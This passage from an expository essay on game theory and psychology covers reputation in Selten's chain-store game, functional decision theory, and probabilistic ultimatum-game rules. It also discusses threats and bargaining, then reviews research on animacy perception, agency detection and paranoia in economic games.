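Someone who can't commit himself to a course of action may still gain by acting as if he had. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a puzzle in which an owner with shops in 20 towns faces a possible rival in each town, one after another. This example uses 100 towns and payoffs that follow a later version of the game. The owner gets 3 in a town where the rival stays away, 0 where they share the market and −1 where he starts a price war. A rival gets 0 for staying away, ½ for sharing the market and −½ in a price war.

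In the last town, the owner has no later competitors to deter, so he shares the market. A price war in the 99th town would therefore not deter the last competitor. The same reasoning applies to each town back to the first, as in the earlier game of stopping or continuing, so a rational owner never starts a price war. Selten himself doubted that a real owner would behave this way, since a few early price wars ought to scare off the remaining competitors.

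In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the owner is enough to make fighting worthwhile. Suppose the rivals think there is one chance in 1,000 that he is a committed type, who starts a price war against every rival regardless of profit. Such an owner would be a reactive process, like a thermostat. An ordinary owner can exploit the rivals' doubt by acting like the committed type.

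A rival stays away if the chance of a price war is above ½. In the last town only a committed owner would fight, so the rival there stays away only if the probability p that the owner is committed is above ½. In the 99th town an ordinary owner may also fight. He fights just often enough that a price war would raise p to ½. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a price war is then 2p, so the rival stays away if p is above ¼. This threshold halves with each earlier town. With ten towns left it is 1/1,024, slightly less than 1/1,000. The rivals therefore stay away from the first 91 towns, and the owner doesn't have to fight in any of them.

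That calculation describes one equilibrium. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a limit on the patient player's losses that holds in every equilibrium of games like this, where a patient player meets a series of opponents who each play once. Suppose the owner fights whenever a rival enters. Any rival who enters must have thought a price war at most ½ likely, so each price war at least doubles the probability that the owner is committed. That probability starts at 1/1,000 and can double only nine times before it would pass 1, so at most nine rivals enter, however many towns there are. Each entry lowers the owner's payoff by 4 compared with being left alone, so fighting every time lowers his total payoff by at most 36.

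In each of the first 91 towns, a rival does best to stay away whether it takes the owner for a machine or for a strategist imitating one. The distinction matters only near the end, when a strategic owner has less left to protect.

The owner's method works only against certain opponents. They must know his record and already think a committed owner is possible, because no record can raise a probability of zero. They must also have no long-run interests of their own to protect. A rival chain that planned to enter all 100 towns might accept several price wars to find out whether the owner was bluffing, or to build its own reputation for never leaving.

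### Deciding as if the prediction depended on the decision

Some decision theorists think the driver could deter the thieves without a reputation or a jammed steering wheel. Logical decision theory is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure, both in its own head and in anyone else's prediction of that output. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out one version and contrasts it with causal decision theory, a standard view in which an agent compares only what each act would cause.

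Their argument starts with the claim that two things can depend on the same calculation without affecting each other. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Someone who predicts the driver's decision using an accurate model of her is like the second calculator, so when she imagines deciding differently, she should imagine that his prediction would have been different too.

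This applies only to things that predict her, or that result from a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers get cancer more often, but the lesion doesn't depend on anybody's reasoning, so giving up smoking makes no one safer. A natural boulder is like the lesion, whereas the thieves put theirs there because they predicted that she would swerve.

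The theory also requires the driver to judge a policy by its results in all the situations it might lead to, even after she knows which one she is in. Even with a boulder in front of her, she should count it in favor of refusal that the thieves would not have rolled one if they had predicted she would refuse.

These premises imply that she should swerve for natural boulders but refuse to swerve for boulders that someone rolled to make her swerve. She should also swerve for a rock that quarry workers knock loose while clearing a ledge, because they would have cleared the ledge whatever drivers did.

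Yudkowsky and Soares apply functional decision theory to a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish damaging information. Once she starts it, the program is a fixed object, and only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer can foresee this. A victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program.

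Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is still less than $1,000. The victim should therefore refuse, even after the letter arrives and refusing is certain to cost $1,000,000. If the blackmailer's error rate is above 0.1%, the same theory recommends paying.

Critics struggle to accept a theory that tells someone to lose $1,000,000 when $1,000 would prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of causal decision theory would pay for the chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one had. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* answers that a causal decision theorist can make the commitment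 without needing a new theory. In practice, the two sides disagree about someone who had no chance to commit beforehand, or didn't think of it.

The driver also has to know which boulders depend on her policy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate diagram of what depends on her decision procedure. They say that working out such a diagram from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The driver faces that problem whenever she sees a boulder. She can use the theory to decide what to do once she knows whether the boulder depends on her policy, but it gives her no method for finding that out.

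### Making a rolled boulder look natural

Thieves who know that the driver swerves only for natural boulders have a reason to make theirs look natural. They can roll them down after heavy rain, from places where the cliff is already crumbling. The more carefully a driver distinguishes objects from agents, the more an agent gains by passing for an object. A hider who imitates a coin passes for an object only until he changes his play, but the thieves never have to reveal themselves.

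Supporters of logical decision theory reply that the disguise is a response to her policy. If someone makes himself or his boulder look natural because he expects her to give way to natural things, she should refuse him as she would any other thief. The earlier test of agency likewise counted a thermostat as an agent only together with its maker. The reply is right about what she would do if she knew the history, but it doesn't help her learn that history.

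She may be able to estimate how many boulders thieves place by comparing full trucks with empty ones. Natural boulders fall equally often in front of both. If full trucks meet a boulder on 21% of trips and empty ones on 1%, then thieves placed about 95% of the boulders in front of full trucks. The thieves could hide this by rolling boulders at empty trucks too, but each would cost them 4 and earn them nothing. If half the trucks were empty, they would have to spend 8 on boulders for every full truck they stopped, which is the most they could gain from it, so the disguise would leave them no profit.

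She learns from this test how many boulders are natural, but not which ones. If she still can't tell them apart, she can swerve just under half the time, for a loss of 0.55 a trip, compared with 0.10 if she recognised every natural boulder.

### Splitting ten dollars

The ultimatum game leads to a similar compromise. A proposer suggests how to divide $10 with a responder. If she accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, both get nothing. They play only once.

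*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares what different decision theories recommend. A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, so a proposer who knows this keeps $9. If the responder is sure to refuse anything below $9, and the proposer can predict this, he does best by offering her $9. Each player would like to be the stubborn one, but if both are stubborn, they get nothing.

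Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. Refusing every lower offer would stop the proposer from exploiting her, but it would also mean that two people whose ideas of fairness differ by one cent get nothing. Yudkowsky's proposal is to accept unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If he wants to keep $6, she accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so he averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5. If he wants to keep $9, she accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. One formula with this effect is

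probability of accepting an offer of q = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01,

for offers below $5. The extra 0.01 in the exponent is what makes the proposer's average fall a little as his demand rises. The table compares this rule with the behaviour of people in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Proposer keeps | Rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
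|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

If the proposer honestly believes that a 6:4 split is fair, the responder still averages $3.33 under the rule, whereas she would get nothing by strictly refusing. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post that restates the rule, also argues for mild refusals because a low offer may be an honest mistake.

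People punished the most unequal offers far more than the rule would. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are pushovers. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which leaves the proposer with an average of $4.90. If more than one in 14 responders accept it 90% of the time, his average rises above $5, and he should offer $3 to everybody. The careful responders then have to refuse more often to make up for the others. As with the drivers and the thieves, one person's policy can fail to deter because the other side responds to the average behavior of the whole group.

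The rule is hard to apply to bargaining with several offers. Suppose the proposer can return with a fair offer after a refusal. He can start by asking for $9, get it 55% of the time and settle for $5 otherwise, which gives him an average of about $7.20. The responder could refuse to hear any second offer, but she would then lose deals with proposers who had good reasons to improve their first offer.

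### Rocks that ask for nine dollars

Yudkowsky also considers a robot that refuses any offer below $9. A proposer who believes someone designed the robot to do this should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. Otherwise people would gain by building such robots, or by turning themselves into something equally simple. But nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field is a natural feature of the world and refusing wouldn't make it yield more.

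When a rock with "9" painted on it takes the proposer's place, the responder can have $1 or nothing. If the rock is natural, she earns $1 by always accepting, but only about $0.56 on average by following the cautious rule of accepting 5/9 of the time. The cautious rule therefore costs her about $0.44.

This cost is small compared with what she could lose to people in disguise. Suppose a share f of the things marked "9" are natural, and the rest are people who would offer a fair split if the disguise didn't pay. If she always accepts, she gets $1 from each of them. If she uses the rule, she gets $0.56 from natural rocks and $5 from everyone else, for an average of

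5 − 4.44f.

This is more than $1 as long as f is below 90%. But if the people in disguise would ask for $9 whatever she did, she would get only $0.56 from them too, and accepting every time would be better for any f. Her choice depends less on how many of the rocks are people than on how many of those people would respond to her policy.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a forum post about logical decision theory (LDT), claims that such a rock can outperform any decision theory. It uses a symmetrical version of the game, in which each player names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

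For any player X, there is a game in which a painted rock does better than X. If X always asks for $1 against a rock marked "9", then the rock gets $9 every time it plays against X. X averages at most $5 against a copy of itself, because the two copies share at most $10. If X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the rock marked "9", then X averages less than $1 there, while a rock marked "1" always gets $1.

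The post admits that a player can't exploit this result by copying the rock. If X yields only to natural rocks, it will refuse someone who has deliberately turned himself into one. One commenter used this to argue that the game rewards players for how they come to ask for $9, not just for asking. Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that no theory does best in every problem. They claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides, and they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. The post's author answered that playing against someone who follows the same theory is a reasonable problem, and that a theory shouldn't be able to exclude its own followers as opponents.

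Other replies questioned what the rock wins, since it has no use for $9. If somebody is waiting to collect the money, the responder is really playing against that person. Another commenter compared the argument to calling a lottery ticket a rational purchase because it won.

Some commenters pointed to Yudkowsky's rule, which limits the rock to an average of just under $5 in the symmetrical game. That is no more than a fair player would get, so the comparison with the rock marked "9" no longer counts against the rule. The comparison with the rock marked "1" still counts against it, but only by the $0.44 that caution costs against a natural rock. The proof is sound, but it establishes only that no way of deciding is best against every opponent. This gives a responder a reason to ask which opponents she is likely to meet.

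### Punishing rocks

In the examples so far, the demands came from rocks. A target could also try to protect herself by behaving like a rock, which Yudkowsky has recommended as a response to threats. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third button, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either presses it. Suppose that otherwise both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0.

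In an example that *blackmail nukes and the prisoners dilemma* credits to Yudkowsky, a baron playing a game with a countess announces that he will defect if she cooperates and press Nuke if she does anything else. If she believes him, she cooperates and gets 0 instead of −100, and he gets 5.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a reason to make this threat against a rock that always defects. The rock can't change its behaviour, so carrying out the threat would leave the threatener with −100 instead of the 1 he would get by defecting too. A rational player should do at least as well as a rock, so she should not make herself able to give in to threats. She should still be able to respond to an offer of trade, which can raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a lower payoff to punish particular ways of deciding.

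*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a forum post from May 2025, argues that an ordinary threatener may have good reason to accept that loss. If people could escape his threats by becoming rocks, all his victims would. He therefore presses Nuke against the occasional rock to convince the others that giving in is safer. Like the owner who fights early rivals, he accepts a loss now because other people are watching.

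Whether this policy benefits him depends on how many targets resist. Pressing Nuke lowers his payoff by 101 compared with defecting against the rock, and each victim who gives in raises it by 4 compared with mutual defection. He needs more than 25 such victims for every rock he punishes, so he comes out ahead only if fewer than about 4% of his targets refuse. The policy would be much easier to sustain if Nuke gave both players −5, because he would then come out ahead as long as fewer than 40% refused. At exactly 40%, his average payoff would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, the same as from mutual defection.

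The post asks whether the target should still refuse when she knows that this threatener will punish her. Considering only their one meeting, she should give in. If she applies the rule from the ultimatum game, she gives in with probability s, chosen so that the threatener averages less than the 3 he could get by cooperating:

5s − 100(1 − s) < 3.

So s must be below about 98.1%. Refusing the other 1.9% of the time lowers her average payoff by about 1.9 against a threatener who doesn't care how she responds.

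The calculation leaves out what he gains elsewhere by punishing her. If the warning to his other victims is worth 50 to him, she has to lower s to about 96.4%. If it is worth 103 or more, no value of s will deter him, because he does at least as well by punishing her as by cooperating. The 2025 objection is therefore strongest when a single punishment influences many people who will give in. Yudkowsky's advice works much better when most potential victims follow it.

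### The same incentive on both sides

All these defences assume that the threatener will choose his policy after considering the target's. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* questions this assumption in a discussion of bargaining between advanced AI systems. The target commits to a fair policy and refuses to adjust it to the threatener's demands, because adjusting would let him exploit her. But the threatener can reason the same way. If he expects many targets to give in to an unconditional demand, he has a reason to make one without first finding out what this target will do.

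In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 2 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither does, they crash and both get −100. A driver who can't influence the other and thinks he will swerve with probability p should go straight if

5p − 100(1 − p) > 2p,

which means p has to be above about 97%. Few drivers would be so sure. But if a crash costs each of them only 5, going straight is better whenever p is above 62.5%. Two drivers who are each 70% sure that the other will swerve will then both go straight and crash, and neither has made a mistake in working out the best choice from what they believed.

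Logical decision theory could prevent the crash if each driver's choice settled what the other would do, as when two copies of one program meet. The post argues that sharing the theory isn't enough, because two agents who accept it may still model the situation differently, pay attention to different evidence or have learned from different opponents. Agents who reason well can be expected to arrive at the same best method for a problem set by nature, but the best method for bargaining depends on the other bargainers.

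Yudkowsky earlier proposed a way for two sides with different ideas of fairness to avoid a fight. Each side first offers the outcome it considers fair and, if the other refuses, offers a series of outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. For example, it might go from 100 points each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. The two sides should eventually meet at an outcome that wastes a little but is much better than a fight. Neither side gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

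The post objects that one side may refuse to take part. A side that expects the other to back down in an ordinary confrontation may not want to make confrontation safer, because the other side could then risk demanding more. The other side could promise not to raise its demand, but that promise is hard to verify because it depends on what that side would have demanded without the arrangement.

The two sides' positions differ in some ways. According to the post, aggressive demands are likely to be less common than fair ones, because more agents will accept a fair demand and an aggressive one is more likely to end in a fight. Targets may also be able to support one another, as the drivers could by agreeing not to swerve for a suspicious boulder. But a threatener with many victims can spread the loss from carrying out one punishment over all of them, while each victim bears her own loss alone.

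The target's commitment may still not be the one that holds. If thieves resolve to keep rolling boulders until the drivers give in, they lose 4 on every boulder that fails to make a driver swerve, while the driver loses 90 more by crashing than by swerving. As long as both sides hold out, the drivers lose more than twenty times as much as the thieves on each boulder.

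## How people decide what is an agent and what is a threat

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her has a second or two to decide whether somebody pushed it, which is too little time to compare policies. People often make such judgements from movement alone. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a two-and-a-half-minute film of simple geometric shapes moving about. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) recounts that viewers tended to describe living beings instead of moving shapes, and that they saw a fight when one triangle shook close to another.

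These viewers took the intentional stance towards shapes that had no goals. Their descriptions were still good summaries of the film, because the people who made it had planned the movements by hand.

### Which movements look alive

A hand-made film couldn't show which features of the movement produced the impression, so later researchers varied them separately. Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed adults a single shape crossing an empty background. The shape looked more alive when it changed speed and direction, especially if its long axis always pointed in the direction it was moving. *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants* describes this work and reports a similar effect in babies. Chasing is another strong cue, and *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* lists many experiments on it with infants and adults.

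Some of this ability seems to need little experience. According to *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs*, newborn babies are sensitive to whether an object moves by itself. Newly hatched chicks prefer self-propelled shapes to shapes that move at a constant speed or only because something hit them. But in *Children's Perception of Animacy*, Hofrichter, Mueller and Rutherford (2021) found that nine-year-olds used more animate phrases to describe moving shapes than five-year-olds did, and that the instructions influenced the youngest children most.

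In the review *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, Parovel (2023) describes the impression that a moving shape is alive as fast, automatic and irresistible. But a stronger impression of life doesn't always help people work out what the shape is doing. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection*, Kawabe (2025) found that the position of a shape's eyes could make it seem more alive without making people better at detecting a chase.

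These cues wouldn't help the driver either, since the thieves' boulders move exactly as natural ones do.

### The same offer from a person and a computer

People's beliefs about the other side can change their behaviour even when the money at stake stays the same. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses $2 loses $2, whether a person or a computer chose the offer. Blount (1995) found in *When social outcomes aren't fair* that people accepted unequal offers more often when a computer picked them at random than when another participant did. A random draw gives both players an equal chance of the larger share, so they may consider the procedure fair even if the result is unequal.

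Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders to compare how they reacted to offers from people and from a computer. Each responder met ten people, then received one offer to split $10 from each of them and ten from a computer. In each set of ten, the responder's share was $5 five times, $3 once, $2 twice and $1 twice. The experimenters had secretly set the people's offers in advance, so both sets came from a fixed process and only the responders' beliefs about it differed.

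They accepted every even split. The table shows how often they refused the lowest offers. The figures for the computer are calculated from the article's statistical tests, assuming the tests included all 38 responses to each kind of offer.

| Offer to the responder | Refused from a person | Refused from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 47% | 16% |
| $1 | 61% | 34% |

The four lowest offers in each set added up to $6. On average, a responder turned down about $3.11 of this when the offers came from people and $1.32 when they came from the computer.

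The responders couldn't expect a refusal to win them better treatment later, because the experimenters had told them that they would play once with each person and that the other people wouldn't learn what they decided. Sanfey and colleagues think anger at unfair treatment explains the difference. The anterior insula, a brain region that is often active when people feel anger or disgust, responded more to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from the computer. It was also more active when the responder went on to refuse. This is only weak evidence about what the responders felt, because the same region responds to pain, hunger and thirst, and 19 people is a small sample.

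Refusing low offers from people and accepting them from machines resembles Yudkowsky's advice to resist unfair offers from people but not from natural rocks. Outside the laboratory, people who refuse low offers may gain a reputation for it, and they may keep the habit in games where nobody will find out. But the responders still refused a third of the computer's $1 offers, which this policy doesn't explain. Some may have disliked unequal splits whatever the cause. When the experimenters asked afterwards what counted as fair, 58% said anything less than half was unfair.

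Later work found similar differences in other games. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews 90 experiments with computer players and concludes that people act more selfishly and rationally towards them, and can often exploit them. *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, reports nine experiments with four standard cooperation games and a new reciprocity game. People cooperated less with an artificial agent than with another person.

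Not every experiment finds a difference. In two experiments, undergraduates repeatedly divided resources between themselves and an unseen partner who could do nothing in return. It made no difference whether they thought the partner was a student or a computer.

A player also can't predict much about how a partner will respond just from knowing that it is a computer. She loses nothing by being selfish towards a program that makes random offers, but being selfish towards one that copies her last move is a miss, because she is treating a partner that responds to her as a fixed object.

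### When frequent false alarms pay

*Religion and Morality* summarises an evolutionary argument, called error management theory, for why people may misjudge what they face more often in one direction than the other. If one of two mistakes regularly did more harm to survival and reproduction, natural selection should have favoured minds that make that mistake less often, even if they make the other one more often. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse made a similar argument, the smoke-detector principle, about defences such as fear and pain. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they burn the toast, because an alarm that stayed silent during a fire would be much worse.

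Suppose a walker hears a rustle in tall grass. A predator causes one rustle in 100, and the wind causes the rest. She loses 1 unit by running away and 200 by staying if there is a predator. If she never runs, she loses an average of 2 per rustle. If she always runs, she loses 1. Running is better whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.5%, so she should run every time, although 99 of every 100 runs will be false alarms.

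She can do better by listening to how loud the rustle is. Suppose a predator makes a loud rustle 90% of the time and the wind makes one 10% of the time. A loud rustle then raises the chance of a predator to about 8.3%, and a quiet one lowers it to about 0.1%. If she runs only from loud rustles, her average loss falls to about 0.31, though about 92% of her flights are still false alarms.

The walker can correctly believe that a loud rustle is probably the wind and run anyway. The argument therefore justifies cautious behaviour, but it doesn't show that people should see predators that aren't there. That conclusion requires another assumption, such as that people react faster if they simply see a predator than if they have to weigh a small chance of one.

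How cautious she should be also depends on how much she loses by running away. If she loses 20, perhaps because she leaves behind the food she has gathered, she should run only when the chance of a predator is above 10%, so she should stay where she is even after a loud rustle. A tendency that evolved when people lost little by running could therefore do harm where they lose more.

### The over-sensitive agency detector

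The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie used this kind of argument to explain religion. Mistaking an approaching predator for a tree in the wind would have been more dangerous for early humans than the opposite mistake. He proposed that people therefore tend to perceive other people who aren't there, as when they see faces in the clouds. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* describes how the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from humans to animals and other agents, and added that people also perceive intentions. Barrett called the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device. On this hypothesis, its false alarms contribute to belief in ghosts, spirits and gods.

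*The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* (2016) says that there is strong evidence for a device for detecting agents, and cites Heider and Simmel's film. But the film can't show that people make more false alarms than misses, because its makers designed the shapes' movements and every viewer saw the same ones. To measure that bias, researchers have to show some displays that contain an agent and some that don't, then count both kinds of mistake.

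Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, did this with 74 people. Each display lasted two seconds. In half of them, 12 moving dots marked the body of a walking person, and in the other half the same dots were scattered over the screen. Between 24 and 192 other moving dots made the walker harder to see. After each display, the participants said whether they had seen a walker. The researchers then calculated each person's bias as

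c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)),

where the hit rate is the share of walkers that the person noticed, and z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A positive c means that the person leans towards saying "no". Someone who notices 60% of the walkers and reports one in 20% of the scattered displays has a c of about 0.29.

As the displays got noisier, c rose with every increase in noise. It should have fallen if ambiguous sights set off an over-sensitive detector. The participants tended to miss walkers rather than see ones that weren't there.

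Szymanek and colleagues also tested an alternative proposed by Marc Andersen, who argues that people see absent agents when they expect to meet one and can't see or hear clearly. The researchers told some participants that 75% of the displays contained a walker and told the others 25%, although the true figure was 50%. Participants told 75% were more inclined to say "yes". The gap between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at the lowest level of noise and 1.55 at the highest. This is similar to what follows from Bayes' rule, since a person with poor evidence should rely more on prior beliefs.

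Part of the gap may have come from some participants seeing nothing in particular when the noise was heaviest and guessing from the percentage they had heard. The effect was also absent in the 26 people who worked out the experiment's purpose before the halfway point.

Neither mistake had consequences for the participants, whereas Guthrie's argument depends on misses being harmful. The results count against a detector that reacts to anything ambiguous, but they don't rule out that people see more agents when they feel in danger.

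The proposed link with religion has little direct support. In 2013 Michiel van Elk found that believers in the paranormal were more likely than sceptics to report a walker who wasn't there. But Szymanek and colleagues found no direct association between supernatural beliefs and bias, and they cite other studies with mixed or negative results. *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* (2015) reports an experiment at a paranormal fair in which visitors classified unclear pictures as faces or houses. The believers had no bias towards faces, while the sceptics were biased towards houses and more often mistook an unclear face for one. Believers in earlier experiments may have been more willing to say "yes" to any question, not just questions about agents.

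The experiments with chicks and newborn babies suggest that some animals, including humans, are born sensitive to self-propelled movement. They don't show that this sensitivity produces too many false alarms, or that predators caused it to evolve. Those parts of the hypothesis rest on assumptions about how much harm each kind of mistake did in the distant past.

### Paranoia in games with real money

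People can also recognise an agent correctly but misjudge whether it is a threat. Paranoia, for example, involves unfounded ideas that other people will deliberately harm them. Paranoia ranges from mild suspicion to delusions, so researchers can study it in the general population.

Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, recruited 3,229 people online and measured their paranoid thoughts with a 32-statement questionnaire. At least five days later, 1,274 of them played as receivers in a dictator game, in which the other player, the dictator, could split $0.50 equally or keep all of it, and the receiver had to accept. Another 1,123 of those surveyed watched a game between two other people. A dictator who keeps everything may simply want the money, or may want the receiver to have none. Participants rated from 1 to 100 how far each motive explained the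 dictator's choice.

Participants rated the motives of dictators, the players who decided how to split the money. On average, they gave self-interest 72.5 and the desire to harm 20.5. More paranoid participants gave higher ratings for harm, even to dictators who had split the money equally. An increase of two standard deviations in paranoia multiplied the odds of a higher harm rating by about 2.3, while seeing an unfair split instead of a fair one multiplied those odds by about 1.75. Paranoia had no clear overall effect on the ratings for self-interest.

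Paranoid people were just as suspicious when they only watched as when the money was their own. Raihani and Bell had expected them to suspect more harm in the second case. They concluded that paranoia involves a negative view of other people in general as well as a sense of personal threat.

More paranoid people also distinguished less between situations. Some dictators started with the money and could give half away, while others could take half or all of it from the receiver. The final amounts were the same, but most people saw more harmful intent in taking than in giving. The most paranoid participants saw a lot of it in both. In an earlier study by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, which used written stories, people with high paranoia were more likely than others to see intent in accidental harm but less likely to see it in deliberate harm. Both results suggest that paranoid people may be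 worse at telling whether someone intends harm, as well as quicker to suspect it.

These ratings don't prove that the suspicions were wrong, because Raihani and Bell had no independent measure of what the dictators wanted. They also didn't ask the participants about past trauma, so they can't rule out that some people became suspicious because others had harmed them.

### What suspicious players did

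In 2013 Lyn Ellett and colleagues found that more paranoid people competed more in a prisoner's dilemma, and that distrust of the other player predicted this better than self-interest did. But a player who competes in that game may be protecting himself or trying to earn more, so his choice alone doesn't reveal his reason.

Raihani and Bell (2017), in *Conflict and cooperation in paranoia*, tried to separate these reasons with 2,132 people from the same survey, about 5% of whom scored above the average for patients with paranoid delusions. Participants divided money in a dictator game, where the receiver's reaction didn't matter, and in an ultimatum game, where the responder could refuse. Before collecting the data, Raihani and Bell predicted that paranoid people would make ordinary dictator donations but higher ultimatum offers, because someone who fears a spiteful refusal should offer more.

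Paranoid people offered less in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Raihani and Bell took this as evidence that self-interest, meaning the desire for a larger payoff, explains the low offers better than distrust does. The low ultimatum offers could also come from proposers who expected the responder to refuse any offer out of spite, and so saw nothing to gain by offering more. But that can't explain the low donations in the dictator game, where nobody could refuse.

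Suspicion did seem to matter when players could punish. After the dictators chose, receivers could pay $0.05 to take $0.15 from the dictator. About 44% were willing to do this for at least one possible donation. When paranoia was two standard deviations higher, the odds of being willing to punish were multiplied by about 1.6, and among those who punished, more paranoid people also punished more generous donations. Among participants who had also taken part in the earlier experiment, the tendency to see harmful intent there partly explained the link between paranoia and punishment. Paranoia had a less consistent effect on refusals in the ultimatum game, where refusing usually cost more than $0.05.

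Each punishment cost the receiver $0.05 and earned them nothing within the game. The effect of the low ultimatum offers on earnings is harder to judge. A proposer who offers $0.20 of the $0.50 instead of $0.25 keeps an extra $0.05 if the responder accepts. If everyone accepts an even split, the lower offer earns more on average only when the chance of refusal is below one in six. The experiment shows that suspicious people spent money on punishment, but not that they earned less overall.

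People with paranoid beliefs may lose more outside the laboratory, where avoiding others also means learning less about them. One account of paranoia holds that anxious people avoid situations that could prove their fears wrong, much as a hunter who always chooses hares never finds out that her partner would have joined her in hunting a stag. Being around others may not be enough to correct the mistake. *Reduction in social learning and increased policy uncertainty about harmful intent*, which analysed 1,784 people in a series of dictator games, found that those with more paranoid beliefs learned less about their partners' intentions from how the partners played.
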